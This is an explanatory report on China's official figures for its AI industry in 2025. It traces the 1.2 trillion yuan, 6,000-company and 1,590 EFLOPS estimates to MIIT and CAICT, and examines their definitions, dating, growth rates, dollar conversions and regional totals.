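# China's official AI industry figures for 2025: 6,000 companies, 1.2 trillion yuan and 1,590 EFLOPS

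## What the ministry announced and the terms needed to read it

On 21 January 2026 Zhang Yunming, a vice minister at China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), gave three figures for the country's artificial intelligence industry in 2025. China had more than 6,000 AI companies, its core AI industry was expected to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan (about $171 billion), and its intelligent computing capacity had reached 1,590 EFLOPS. "Core AI industry" officially covers businesses that make or sell AI chips, infrastructure, models and applications, but not the wider economy that uses AI. "Intelligent computing capacity" is the official term for the combined rated speed of computing equipment built for AI, measured in EFLOPS.

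On 2 December 2026, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) that Wei Wei, director of MIIT's science and technology department, had again put the core industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, now with more than 6,600 companies. The dollar value had risen to about $179 billion only because the exchange rate had changed.

Zhang did not express the same confidence in all three figures, so anyone using them has to start with what he said.

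### The press conference

The State Council Information Office, which organises the Chinese government's press conferences, called this one to present the 2025 results for industry and telecommunications. Zhang took questions with two MIIT spokespeople, Tao Qing and Xie Cun. Two days later, the trade newspaper *China Electronics News* printed an edited transcript titled *2025年工业和信息化发展成效显著* (2026), roughly "Notable results in industry and informatisation in 2025". AI was one of many topics, which also included small businesses, humanoid robots and mobile networks.

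A journalist asked which industries "AI + manufacturing" would support first, and how the government would balance innovation against the unemployment or foreign restrictions that might follow from it. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) had set out the plan of that name two weeks earlier. Zhang began with a review of the past year and gave all three figures in its opening part, on the industry's foundations, although no one had asked how big the AI industry was.

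Zhang said computing capacity had "reached" (达) 1,590 EFLOPS, without naming a source or hedging. He introduced the other two figures with 据有关机构测算, "according to calculations by relevant institutions", but did not name the institutions. He said the number of companies "exceeded" 6,000 in 2025, while the industry's size was "expected" (预计) to pass 1.2 trillion yuan. The yuan figure was therefore a provisional outside estimate, which is unsurprising because the announcement came three weeks into January and Chinese listed companies had until the end of April to publish their annual reports.

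Later in the same press conference, Xie Cun, who heads MIIT's information and communications department, said in answer to a question about infrastructure that computing capacity was "over" (超过) 1,590 EFLOPS. He also said China had built 42 "ten-thousand-card" computing clusters, each with at least 10,000 AI chips. "Reached" and "over" are compatible if 1,590 is a rounded-down total. Neither official gave a date for the capacity figure.

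English-language reports left out much of this detail. Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) kept the word "expected" but dropped the "relevant institutions" and credited the numbers to the ministry. China Daily quoted Zhang as saying "Industry estimates suggest", which implies that the estimates came from companies or trade bodies, although the Chinese phrase could just as well cover a government institute. The business magazine Caixin wrote in *China's AI Industry Tops $172 Billion as Manufacturing Integration Accelerates* (2026) that the industry had "exceeded an estimated 1.2 trillion yuan" in value. Zhang's word was 规模 ("scale"), which is vaguer than "value".

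The fullest English transcript, by the metals-market information company SMM (2026), covers the whole session but has a different fault. It puts parts of the AI answer into the future tense, so that the number of companies "will exceed 6,000" by 2025, although Zhang was speaking in January 2026 about a year that had ended. The Chinese text is the one to follow for the exact status of the figures.

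The rest of Zhang's answer was mostly a list of achievements:

- Chinese companies had released several AI chips, and Chinese models led the world's open-source ecosystem.
- Smart-glasses shipments had passed 1.78 million pairs in the first three quarters of 2025, and nearly 80% of these were AI glasses.
- AI was in use in steel, non-ferrous metals, power and telecommunications. One home-appliance maker, which Zhang did not name, had raised the accuracy of its visual inspection to 99.98%.
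- A national AI industry investment fund had started work with 60 billion yuan.
- More than 40 key national and industry standards had come out during the year.

Zhang turned to the question only after that. He said the ministry would focus on software programming, new materials, drug research and telecommunications, and would try to speed up work on chips for training AI models. He argued that technology restructures employment without eliminating it, and that earlier industrial revolutions had ended with new jobs. He said little about foreign restrictions beyond calling for international cooperation.

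### The four bodies behind Chinese AI statistics

MIIT makes policy for manufacturing and telecommunications, and China Daily calls it the country's top industry regulator. It is also responsible for growing the AI industry. Zhang described its work in 2025 as both developing that industry and spreading AI through manufacturing. The ministry therefore has a stake in the numbers it announces, which doesn't make them wrong but is a reason to ask who calculated them.

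The institution Zhang had in mind is probably the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, describes CAICT as subordinate to MIIT, with technical departments that advise on standards, trials and emerging technologies. CAICT also publishes estimates of the AI industry's size and number of companies. Both of Zhang's figures appear in its research report on the industry, *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）*, which gives the 1.2 trillion yuan as the academy's own calculation. If Zhang meant CAICT, the ministry was quoting its own research institute, and matching numbers in the two sources come from a single estimate.

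The National Data Administration is the government body for data policy, and much of its AI work concerns training data. According to Xinhua, its deputy director Xia Bing said in December 2026 that it had guided 106 industry consortia in building high-quality datasets and had set up a data-labelling network across seven pilot cities and 32 others. The administration also publishes its own computing-capacity figures, so there can be more than one official number for what sounds like the same thing.

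The fourth body is the National Bureau of Statistics of China, which most people would expect to be the source of a national economic figure. According to its *About NBS* (2007), the bureau answers directly to the State Council, China's cabinet, and is in charge of the country's statistics and economic accounting. One of its departments computes gross domestic product (GDP). The bureau's *Brief Introduction* to its national accounts says that GDP data for the latest year may be revised as more information comes in. Zhang did not credit any of his three figures to the bureau, and he mentioned no similar procedure for revising the 1.2 trillion yuan after companies had closed their books.

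### Revenue and value added

The term "scale" doesn't make clear what the 1.2 trillion yuan measures. The two main possibilities are revenue and value added, which can differ by a factor of two or more for the same businesses.

Revenue is what a company receives from sales. Value added is a company's output minus the goods and services it buys to produce that output. In an invented supply chain, a chipmaker, assumed to buy nothing from other companies, sells a chip to a server maker for 60,000 yuan. The server maker builds the chip into a server and sells the server to a cloud firm for 100,000 yuan. The cloud firm rents out computing time on the server and collects 130,000 yuan from its customers.

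| Company | Revenue (yuan) | Purchases from the company before (yuan) | Value added (yuan) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chipmaker | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| Server maker | 100,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Cloud firm | 130,000 | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 290,000 | 160,000 | 130,000 |

The revenues add up to 290,000 yuan, although the final customers paid only 130,000. That total includes the price of the chip three times, in the chipmaker's sale, in the price of the server and in the price of the computing time. Value added includes it only once, so the right-hand column adds up to what the final customers paid.

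Total revenue also depends on how companies are organised. If the server maker bought the chipmaker, the sale of the chip would become an internal transfer and the chain's revenue would fall to 230,000 yuan. The same people would be making the same goods, and value added would still be 130,000 yuan. For the same output, an industry with many specialised firms trading with one another will report more revenue than one with a few large integrated firms.

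(The example assumes that the cloud firm wears out its server within the year. National accountants class a longer-lived server as an investment and do not deduct its price from the cloud firm's output. That narrows the gap between the two totals but doesn't close it, because the chip is still in the revenue total more often than it should be.)

GDP is the sum of value added across the economy. Wang (2026), reporting the statistics bureau's preliminary results in *China Information News*, gave China's GDP for 2025 as 140.19 trillion yuan, with 9.33 trillion from agriculture and other primary industries, 49.97 trillion from industry and construction, and 80.89 trillion from services. If the 1.2 trillion yuan is value added, AI makes up a little under 0.9% of the Chinese economy. If it is revenue, the share is smaller, and calculating it would require knowing what the companies bought from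 one another and from outside the industry.

Zhang used precise terms elsewhere in the press conference. He said the *value added* of larger industrial enterprises had grown by 5.9%, and that the digital industry, a much broader category than AI, had *revenue* of about 38.3 trillion yuan and profits of 3.1 trillion. But he described the AI figure only as the industry's "scale". In Chinese industry reports that word often means revenue, but it may not here.

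### EFLOPS and FP16

The computing figure has a similar gap in its definition. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOPS stands for floating-point operations per second, and the E stands for "exa", or 10^18 (a quintillion). One EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS, and 1,590 EFLOPS is 1.59 × 10^21 operations per second.

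The 1,590 EFLOPS figure is a total of rated speeds. A chip's rated speed is the maximum number of operations per second its manufacturer says it can perform. The total adds up these ratings as if every chip in the country were running at full speed at once. It measures installed equipment and does not measure how much work that equipment does.

The rating also depends on the format in which the chip stores numbers. FP16 uses 16 binary digits, or bits, for each number: one for the sign, five for the order of magnitude and ten for the digits themselves. That gives about three significant decimal figures, which is too imprecise for many scientific calculations but generally enough for neural networks. Shorter formats let a chip do more operations in the same time, and on many AI chips, halving the length roughly doubles the rated speed. If such chips had a combined rating of 1,590 EFLOPS in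 FP16, the same chips could be rated at about 3,200 EFLOPS in an 8-bit format.

A capacity figure is therefore incomplete without a number format, and neither Zhang nor Xie gave one in January. Zhang gave one at the ministry's next quarterly press conference, on 21 April 2026, when he put intelligent computing capacity at 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March. The transcript by Lu (2026), *电子信息制造业新产品、新模式、新场景不断涌现*, has "(FP16)" directly after the number. The January figure is very probably in FP16 too, since the same official was updating the same indicator and it would be odd for the ministry to switch formats without saying so. If the January figure were in an 8-bit format, capacity in FP16 terms would have more than doubled in three months.

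## Tracing the figures to their source and date

The 1.2 trillion yuan figure was already more than a month old when Zhang's press conference made it widely known. Because news reports mostly repeat one another, finding the figure's origin means looking for its earliest appearance in Chinese and then checking which year it covers. That search leads to CAICT, the ministry's research institute.

### CAICT's calculation

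On 14 December 2025 CAICT gave Chinese journalists what it called a "preliminary calculation" (初步测算). *今年人工智能核心产业规模有望超万亿元* (People's Daily, 2025) reported that CAICT expected the core AI industry to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan that year. The news site Huanqiu (2025), in *2025年人工智能核心产业规模有望破万亿元*, reported that Wei Kai, who heads CAICT's AI research institute, gave the same figure and said growth would be faster than in 2024. The calculation could not have used full-year data, because more than two weeks of the year remained.

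CAICT's research report of January 2026 then included the 1.2 trillion yuan figure, next to the company count that Zhang also used. The report's first page also dates the company count to the end of 2025 and gives CAICT's yuan figure for 2024, which was more than 900 billion, up 24%. Like Zhang, CAICT wrote "expected" about the 2025 yuan figure but not about the company count, so the "relevant institutions" he mentioned were most likely CAICT.

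The report is dated only by month, so it may have come out before or after Zhang spoke on 21 January. The order doesn't matter for the money figure, because the December statements came before both.

CAICT doesn't explain its method on that page, and none of the report's six chapters is about measuring the industry. They cover technology, applications, the supporting ecosystem, safety, international cooperation and the outlook. The opening paragraph has no figure for computing capacity, so the 1,590 EFLOPS can be traced no further than the ministry.

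Wang Aihua, a deputy chief engineer at CAICT, released the 2024 figure earlier, in September 2025, as Sun (2025) reported in *2024年全球人工智能IT总投资规模超3000亿美元*. Wang's figure was for the "AI industry", but CAICT later gave the same amount and growth rate for the "core AI industry". CAICT dropped "core" again in August 2026. The two labels seem to mean the same thing in its announcements, so a headline without "core" is not evidence of a wider category.

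### The money figure by date

Analysts at CCID, another research institute under MIIT, soon misdated the 2024 figure. Their outlook for the year, *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁* (2026), appeared in *China Electronics News* on 13 January 2026 and cited MIIT for the claim that the core industry had exceeded 900 billion yuan "as of September 2025". In CAICT's release, the 900 billion was for the whole of 2024, and only the number of companies ran to September 2025. Xinhua's *China's AI industry thrives with over 5,300 enterprises* (2025) dates the two figures separately.

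This mistake can easily lead to another. At a constant rate, 900 billion yuan in nine months would come to exactly 1.2 trillion in twelve, but the match with the 2025 estimate is a coincidence and does not independently confirm it.

| Date of statement | Speaker or body | Amount (yuan) | Period it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Wang Aihua, CAICT | Over 900 billion, up 24% | 2024 |
| 14 December 2025 | Wei Kai, CAICT | Over 1.2 trillion, forecast | 2025 |
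| 26 December 2025 | MIIT year-end conference | Over 1 trillion | 2025 |
| 13 January 2026 | CCID, crediting MIIT | Over 900 billion | "As of September 2025", in fact 2024 |
| January 2026 | CAICT research report | Over 1.2 trillion, expected | 2025 |
| 21 January 2026 | Zhang Yunming, MIIT | Over 1.2 trillion, expected | 2025 |
| 5 March 2026 | Li Lecheng, MIIT | Over 1.2 trillion | 2025 |
| 7 July 2026 | Gan Xiaobin, MIIT | Over 1.2 trillion | 2025 |
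| 3 August 2026 | CAICT | Over 1.2 trillion, up 40% | 2025 |
| 24 November 2026 | Yao Jia, MIIT | Over 750 billion, expected | First half of 2026 |
| 2 December 2026 | Wei Wei, MIIT | Over 1.2 trillion | Not stated |

The "over 1 trillion" yuan figure from the ministry's year-end conference predates Zhang's announcement, though a copy with a later date can make it look like a downgrade. The Henan provincial government's website dates Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) to 10 February 2026, nearly three weeks after the announcement. But the text has "January to November this year" in a passage about 2025, so it must date from that December. The Associated Press of Pakistan's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trln yuan in 2025* (2025) is the same story with its original dateline, 26 December.

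The two amounts for the industry's size do not conflict either, because any amount above 1.2 trillion yuan is also above 1 trillion. In December, a People's Daily article gave the lower amount in its headline and the higher one in its text.

Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) dropped the word "expected" from the figure in March, when Li Lecheng, the minister of industry and information technology, spoke to reporters during the annual session of China's legislature. The deadline for listed companies' annual reports was still eight weeks away, so the change can't reflect a full set of accounts.

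Officials continued to treat the 1.2 trillion yuan figure as an estimate. When Gan Xiaobin, a deputy director of the ministry's science and technology department, repeated it in July, he introduced it with 据测算, "by calculation", as Qian, Jin and Huang (2026) reported in *产业与资本双线提速，AI成中国经济强劲增量*. CAICT used almost the same phrase in August, and Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) kept the word "estimated". The figure is therefore best quoted as an estimate.

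### Growth of 33% or 40%

An increase from 900 billion yuan, CAICT's figure for 2024, to 1.2 trillion in 2025 is growth of 33%. *中国信通院：2025年中国人工智能产业规模超1.2万亿元 同比增40%* (Xu, 2026) gives CAICT's own growth figure as 40%. The three numbers can't all be exact, because 40% growth from exactly 900 billion yuan would bring the total to 1.26 trillion, and a total of exactly 1.2 trillion would require a 2024 starting point of about 857 billion.

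The lower starting point would mean that CAICT had revised its 2024 figure downwards. Its more detailed numbers suggest that it hadn't. CAICT divides the industry into three segments, and TechNode's *China holds 15% of global AI firms* (2025) gives their size in 2024 as 309.9 billion, 31.5 billion and 566.5 billion yuan. That makes a total of 907.9 billion. In August 2026 CAICT put the growth of the same segments in 2025 at 59%, 189% and 22%. Applying those rates gives:

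309.9 × 1.59 + 31.5 × 2.89 + 566.5 × 1.22 ≈ 1,275 billion yuan

This is 40.4% more than 907.9 billion, so the 40% is consistent with the original figure for 2024. The 33% comes from dividing two minimums, which CAICT got by rounding the 2024 total down by about 8 billion yuan and the 2025 total down by about 75 billion.

This calculation puts the largest segment at 54.2% of the industry in 2025, whereas CAICT's figure is 55%. Rounding in the growth rates doesn't fully explain the difference, so CAICT may have made small changes to the segments. The total still produces growth of 40% without revision, and about 1.27 trillion yuan is the best available reading of "over 1.2 trillion". Anyone who uses that number should label it as derived.

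The detail can't show whether CAICT's estimate for 2025 changed after companies had published their accounts. The institute gave the same minimum, 1.2 trillion yuan, in January and August, and it would have used the same wording in January whether it had calculated 1.21 trillion or 1.27 trillion.

Errors in growth rates are much larger when the two years come from different series. *人工智能产业将保持高速增长态势* (*China Electronics News*, 2024) put the core industry's 2023 size at 500 billion yuan. Comparing that with CAICT's 900 billion for 2024 gives growth of 80%, while CAICT calculated 24%. CAICT's rate implies a 2023 total of about 730 billion.

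The China Internet Network Information Center gave a different figure for 2024, putting the AI industry at more than 700 billion yuan, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *China's AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (2025). Growth from 700 billion to 1.2 trillion would be 71%. But the two series probably differ in what they include or how they estimate it, so CAICT's 2025 figure should be compared only with CAICT's own figure for 2024.

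### Figures for 2026

On 24 November Yao Jia, also a deputy director of MIIT's science and technology department, gave an official estimate for the first half of 2026. Yao said that by calculation the core industry was "expected" to exceed 750 billion yuan in that period, although it had ended almost five months earlier. Yao was speaking at a press conference on international AI standards, which Wu (2026) covered in *今年上半年 我国人工智能核心产业规模预计超7500亿元*.

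Doubling the first-half figure gives 1.5 trillion yuan for the whole year, about 18% more than the 1.27 trillion derived for 2025. That would be a sharp slowdown and would fall short of the official forecast. *人工智能技术产业迎来爆发式增长* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2026) reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, expects the core industry to grow by 30% or more in 2026. Growth of 30% would take the total to about 1.65 trillion yuan and require roughly 900 billion in the second half.

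Doubling is a crude method, however, because the 750 billion is another minimum and many businesses sell more towards the end of the year. The fair comparison would be with the first half of 2025, but it can't be made without a CAICT or MIIT figure for that period.

On 2 December, eight days after Yao spoke, state television repeated the older figure, reporting that the core industry "currently" (目前) exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan. It did not name a year. Xinhua attributed the figure to Wei Wei, the head of Yao's department. But the Chinese text by Wang, Sun and Du (2026), *我国人工智能核心产业规模超1.2万亿元*, gives the figure in the reporters' own words and quotes Wei on AI use in manufacturing, humanoid robots and sales of AI devices.

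This is most likely the 2025 figure with its year missing, since ministry officials had been repeating it since January. It could conceivably be a running total for 2026, because 750 billion yuan in six months would become 1.25 trillion in ten at the same rate, but nothing in the text supports that reading. Either way, it does not show that the industry failed to grow for a year, or that it passed 1.2 trillion only in December.

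### A wrong source and a moving dollar value

China Daily's English-language article *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (February 2026) gets both the source and the year wrong. It cites the National Bureau of Statistics for its report that China had more than 6,000 AI companies and that the core industry would probably surpass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2026, up nearly 30%. The Chinese Academy of Engineering reposted the article on its website.

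These are Zhang's two estimates from three weeks earlier, and even the word "expected" is the same. The bureau does not appear to have published either. A 30% rise to 1.2 trillion yuan would also put the 2025 figure at about 920 billion, close to CAICT's figure for 2024, so the whole series seems to be dated a year late. The misattribution matters more than the wrong date because it makes a research institute's estimate look like a national statistic.

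Dollar values also need care, because reports converted the 1.2 trillion yuan at different exchange rates. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025) put it at about $170 billion. China Daily's (2026) version of Xinhua's story on Zhang's announcement gave $171.39 billion. CGTN's *Value of China's AI industry hit 1.2 tln yuan in 2025* (2026), published the day after Li's remarks in March, gave $165.78 billion. By December, the figure in Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) was $180.1 billion. Dividing 1.2 trillion by each dollar value gives the rate used.

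| Date | Outlet | Dollar value (billions) | Implied yuan per dollar |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 14 December 2025 | Xinhua | 170 | 7.06 |
| January 2026 | China Daily, from Xinhua | 171.39 | 7.00 |
| 13 February 2026 | China Daily | 166 | 7.23 |
| 5 March 2026 | Xinhua | 173.9 | 6.90 |
| 6 March 2026 | CGTN | 165.78 | 7.24 |
| 4 August 2026 | Xinhua | 176.7 | 6.79 |
| 2 December 2026 | Xinhua | 178.9 | 6.71 |
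| 3 December 2026 | Global Times | 180.1 | 6.66 |

Xinhua's exchange rates fall steadily as the yuan gains value. The rates of 7.23 and 7.24 are out of line with the others and may be out of date. CGTN and Xinhua reported the same remarks by the minister a day apart, but CGTN's dollar value is $8 billion lower. A reader who compared CGTN's March number with Global Times' December number would see growth of almost 9%, although the yuan figure had not changed. The two outlets also translate "scale" differently, as "output value" and "market size".

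Quoting the yuan amount is safest. If readers need dollars, the average exchange rate for 2025 is the sensible one to use, since the figure covers that whole year, and the rate should appear next to the result. Growth calculations should never use the published dollar values. Xinhua converted the 2024 figure to $126.7 billion in October 2025 and the 2025 figure to $178.9 billion in December 2026, a rise of 41%. That rise combines the misleading 33% with fourteen months of a rising yuan, so its closeness to CAICT's 40% does not confirm CAICT's figure.

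## What the 1.2 trillion yuan counts

CAICT has announced its 1.2 trillion yuan estimate several times without explaining what it includes. The Chinese releases call the figure the industry's "scale", a vague word that English-language reports have replaced with more precise terms. CGTN called it "output value", Global Times called it "market size", and Xinhua reported in March 2026 that the core industry "was valued at" more than 1.2 trillion yuan. Output value is the value of what an industry produces in a given period, whereas market size is what customers spend, which can include spending on imports. A valuation is what investors would pay for the companies.

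The 1.2 trillion yuan figure can't be a valuation, because the ministry has also given an amount for half a year. Yao Jia's *工信部：今年上半年我国AI核心产业规模预计超7500亿元* (China.com.cn, 2026) puts the core industry at over 750 billion yuan for the first half of 2026. Sales and output add up over time, so a six-month total is normally smaller than a full-year one, but a company's value isn't a total for a period. If both amounts were valuations, China's AI companies would have lost more than a third of their value in six months, while officials were reporting growth.

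### Probably revenue

The best evidence that "scale" means revenue comes from English reports on CAICT's figures for 2024. TechNode reported that the infrastructure segment had "generated RMB 309.9 billion in revenue" that year, which is one of the three segment figures that add up to CAICT's total. Xinhua also used "revenue" for all three segments. This evidence isn't conclusive, because both reports rely on the same CAICT data and "revenue" may be a translator's choice. Sun's Chinese article, which gives the same total, uses only 规模 ("scale").

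Revenue is still the most likely meaning, so AI's share of GDP is probably smaller than the 0.9% that value added would imply.

Even if the figure is revenue, CAICT does not appear to have published several details that anyone would need to reproduce it:

- whether it counts all of an AI company's revenue or only the part that comes from AI
- whether it counts the full price of a phone, computer or car that contains AI
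- whether it removes sales from one AI company to another
- how it treats exports, and foreign companies' sales in China
- whether the data come from company accounts, a survey or a statistical model.

The first three could each change the total by hundreds of billions of yuan. CAICT's breakdown of the industry gives some idea of how much.

### The three segments

CAICT divides the industry into three parts: foundations, models and frameworks, and applications. It doesn't define these parts in its announcements, but they closely match the categories in the ministry's guide to AI standards, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）* (2024). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has an English translation, *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024).

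The guide describes four layers. The foundation layer covers computing power, algorithms and data. The framework layer covers the software tools developers use to build models, and the model layer covers large models and related products. The application layer covers the use of AI in particular industries. CAICT's three segments appear to be the same four layers with frameworks and models combined.

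Liu Liang's report for China News Service on CAICT's August 2026 release gives each segment's share of the industry in 2025 and its growth from 2024. The third column below shows each share multiplied by 1.2 trillion yuan. Dividing that amount by one plus the segment's growth rate gives an implied amount for 2024. The last column compares this with the figure CAICT published for that year.

| Segment | Share in 2025 | Amount in 2025 (billion yuan) | Growth | Implied amount in 2024 | CAICT's figure for 2024 |
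|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Applications | 55% | 660 | 22% | 541 | 566.5 |
| Foundations | 38% | 456 | 59% | 287 | 309.9 |
| Models and frameworks | 7% | 84 | 189% | 29 | 31.5 |
| Total | 100% | 1,200 | 40% | 857 | 907.9 |

The parts match CAICT's overall growth rate, since 1,200 billion yuan is 40% more than 857 billion. The implied amounts for 2024 are 4% to 8% below CAICT's figures because the 1.2 trillion total is rounded down. Starting from CAICT's 2024 figures instead gives about 691 billion yuan for applications, 493 billion for foundations and 91 billion for models and frameworks in 2025. These are probably closer to the amounts CAICT calculated.

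This is a weaker check than it may seem. The growth rate depends only on the shares and the segments' own growth:

1 ÷ (0.55/1.22 + 0.38/1.59 + 0.07/2.89) ≈ 1.40

This formula does not use the total, so the result would be 40% whether the industry was worth 1.2 trillion yuan or 12 trillion. The check shows that CAICT's percentages are consistent with one another, but it provides no evidence about the size of the industry.

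The breakdown is more useful for finding where the growth came from. The foundation layer, which includes chips and computing, accounted for about 183 billion of the 367 billion yuan increase, or half. Applications added 125 billion, and models and frameworks added 60 billion. In December 2025 CAICT had instead emphasised manufacturing. People's Daily reported then that the use of large models in manufacturing was driving the industry's growth, because manufacturing's share of application cases had risen from 19.9% to 25.9%. That share is based on the number of cases rather than the money involved.

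Foundations were already the fastest-growing segment in 2024, when they grew by 54%, compared with 18% for models and frameworks and 13% for applications. Working back one more year from those rates shows that foundations rose from about 28% of the industry in 2023 to 34% in 2024 and 38% in 2025, while the share of applications fell from 69% to 62% and then to 55%. The applications segment itself still grew by 22% in 2025. China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) reports that applications "accounted for 55 percent" of the industry, "up 22 percent year-on-year", which could be misread as a rise in their share.

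The 189% growth in models and frameworks came from a small base and was far slower than the growth in the use of models. CAICT's research report of January 2026 forecast that customers of China's public cloud services would run about 2,000 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) through large models in 2025. It compared this with an estimate of 114 trillion for 2024 by the market research company IDC. Token use therefore grew more than seventeenfold by these figures, while the segment's revenue nearly tripled. The two figures differ in scope, since the segment also includes frameworks and models that customers run on their own equipment. Even so, the gap suggests that the price per token fell sharply, and that revenue is a poor guide to how much people use AI.

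### Whole products and repeated sales

The "core AI industry" is supposed to exclude the wider economy that uses AI, yet applications are its largest segment. If a software company sells an inspection system to a steel mill, the system clearly belongs to the AI industry and the steel does not. The boundary is less clear when the mill builds its own system, or when a manufacturer puts AI into a product that people would have bought anyway.

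According to TechNode, AI-powered phones, computers and connected cars drove the growth of the applications segment in 2024. At an assumed price of 150,000 yuan per car, fewer than four million cars would have equaled the value of the whole segment that year, and China makes well over 20 million cars a year. CAICT must therefore be counting only some connected cars or only part of their price.

Phones and computers are harder to rule out. MIIT's Wei Wei told Wang and colleagues that shipments of AI phones, AI computers and other smart devices had passed 100 million in the first half of 2026. At an assumed average of 3,000 yuan each, they would have sold for 300 billion yuan, equal to 40% of the ministry's 750 billion for the same six months. If CAICT attributed 5% of each device's price to AI, the same sales would add only 15 billion. The 3,000 yuan price and the 5% share are invented, but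 the range is realistic enough to show how much the total depends on what portion of a device's price CAICT counts, which it hasn't explained.

Double counting could matter as much, if CAICT adds up revenue without removing sales between AI companies. The foundation segment largely sells things that other AI companies buy. At the extreme, if companies in the other two segments bought everything that foundation companies sold, the industry's sales to outside customers in 2025 would be about 780 billion yuan, and the remaining 493 billion would be trade within the industry.

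The true amount could be higher or lower than 780 billion. Banks, factories and government bodies also buy computing power directly, which would raise the amount. But chipmakers and server makers are probably both in the foundation segment, and sales between them would lower the amount. Because the foundation segment is growing faster than the rest of the industry, repeated counting may also have made total revenue grow faster than sales to outside customers.

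### A boundary still being drawn

CAICT is working on a standard that could settle some of these questions. In March 2025 MIIT asked for comments on a list of proposed industry standards, *2025年第三批行业标准制修订计划* (2025), which included a "reference for defining the boundary of the AI industry" (人工智能产业边界界定参考) and a method for identifying AI companies. CAICT was the first drafter listed for the boundary standard, followed by the Beijing Information Technology Development Centre, the Jiangsu AI society and the Shenzhen AI industry association. The National Bureau of Statistics was not listed as a drafter.

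The ministry allowed 12 months for the work and classed the standard as "recommended", so using it would be voluntary. In August 2026 China Daily reported that CAICT had led the drafting of both standards, which were meant to give statisticians, policymakers and businesses a common basis. The article doesn't mention whether MIIT had approved or published them.

It is also unclear whether the 1.2 trillion yuan estimate follows the draft. CAICT published its 2024 total only six months after the ministry requested comments, so at least the first estimate in the series probably came before a finished standard. If CAICT later defines the industry differently, it will have to recalculate 2024 and 2025, or its growth rates will partly reflect the new definition.

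A standard of this kind differs from an official statistical classification, which assigns each business activity to a category so that statisticians can collect data on it. China's National Bureau of Statistics issued a classification for the digital economy as a whole in 2021, but for AI there have mainly been proposals.

Peng Gang, Peng Xiaoxiao and Chen Dandan, of Southwestern University of Finance and Economics, wrote in *人工智能统计与核算问题研究* (2022) that neither China nor the rest of the world had a uniform standard for measuring AI. They proposed dividing AI into foundations, products and applications. They also designed a satellite account, a set of tables that measures an activity spread across many industries while staying consistent with the national accounts. One of these, a supply and use table, would record what each part of the industry produces and who buys it. Statisticians could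 use it to remove the repeated sales that may be in CAICT's total.

Four years later, Zhu, Geng and He (2026) wrote in *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* that AI still had no universally recognised definition. Geng works at the National Bureau of Statistics' research institute, and Zhu and He are at Zhejiang Gongshang University. They presented the work as a poster in May at the 2026 IAOS Conference, a meeting on official statistics.

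They first choose industries from China's standard industrial classification and count every company in them. For companies in other industries, they search the descriptions of main business activities for 110 keywords and ask government departments to confirm that the matches do AI work.

The paper's catalogue of core AI industries for Zhejiang province is very broad. Its 29 industries include chip manufacturing, all computer manufacturing, online games, 3D printers, financial information services and the internet platforms that people use for everyday services. Under the counting method, a company that makes ordinary computers would belong to the core AI industry even if it had no AI products. The keywords are also broad and include "computer", "database" and "blockchain", although the departments' check should remove some false matches.

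Zhu and colleagues tested the method on "Region A", where the core AI industry's operating revenue rose by 11.6% in 2024 and its total profit fell by 2.1%. CAICT's national growth rate for the same year was 24%. A single region can't show that the national rate is wrong, but the comparison illustrates how growth figures can depend on the definition of the industry. A definition that includes large, mature businesses will usually give a bigger industry with slower growth than a narrow one.

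The source of the data matters as well as the definition. The National Bureau of Statistics' rules for monitoring the digital economy, *数字经济统计监测制度* (2026), come under China's Statistics Law, which requires companies to report truthfully and completely. Companies that give false data can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, or 500,000 in serious cases. CAICT has not said that its AI estimate uses data from surveys covered by that law.

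### Why the regional figures don't add up

Local governments publish their own totals, which should offer a check on the national one. According to CAICT's August release, Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shandong together made up more than 80% of the industry in 2025. That would be at least 960 billion of the 1.2 trillion yuan, or about 1.02 trillion if the unrounded total is 1.275 trillion.

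By its own figures, Shanghai alone accounts for nearly half of the 1.2 trillion yuan. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) puts the city's AI industry at more than 550 billion yuan, up more than 30%. The city's economic commission announced the estimate on 6 January, less than a week after the year ended.

The published amounts for Beijing are for 2024 and 2026. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) gives "nearly RMB 350 billion" for the core industry in 2024, and Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026) gives a target of more than 550 billion for 2026. Steady growth between the two would be about 25% a year and would put 2025 at around 440 billion.

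The table compares the two cities with CAICT's national totals of 908 billion yuan for 2024 and about 1,275 billion for 2025. Shanghai's 2024 amount is its 2025 figure divided by 1.3.

| | 2024 (billion yuan) | Share of CAICT's total | 2025 (billion yuan) | Share of CAICT's total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beijing | 350 | 39% | 440 (interpolated) | 35% |
| Shanghai | 420 (derived) | 46% | 550 | 43% |
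| Both cities | 770 | 85% | 990 | 78% |
| Left for the rest of China | 138 | 15% | 285 | 22% |

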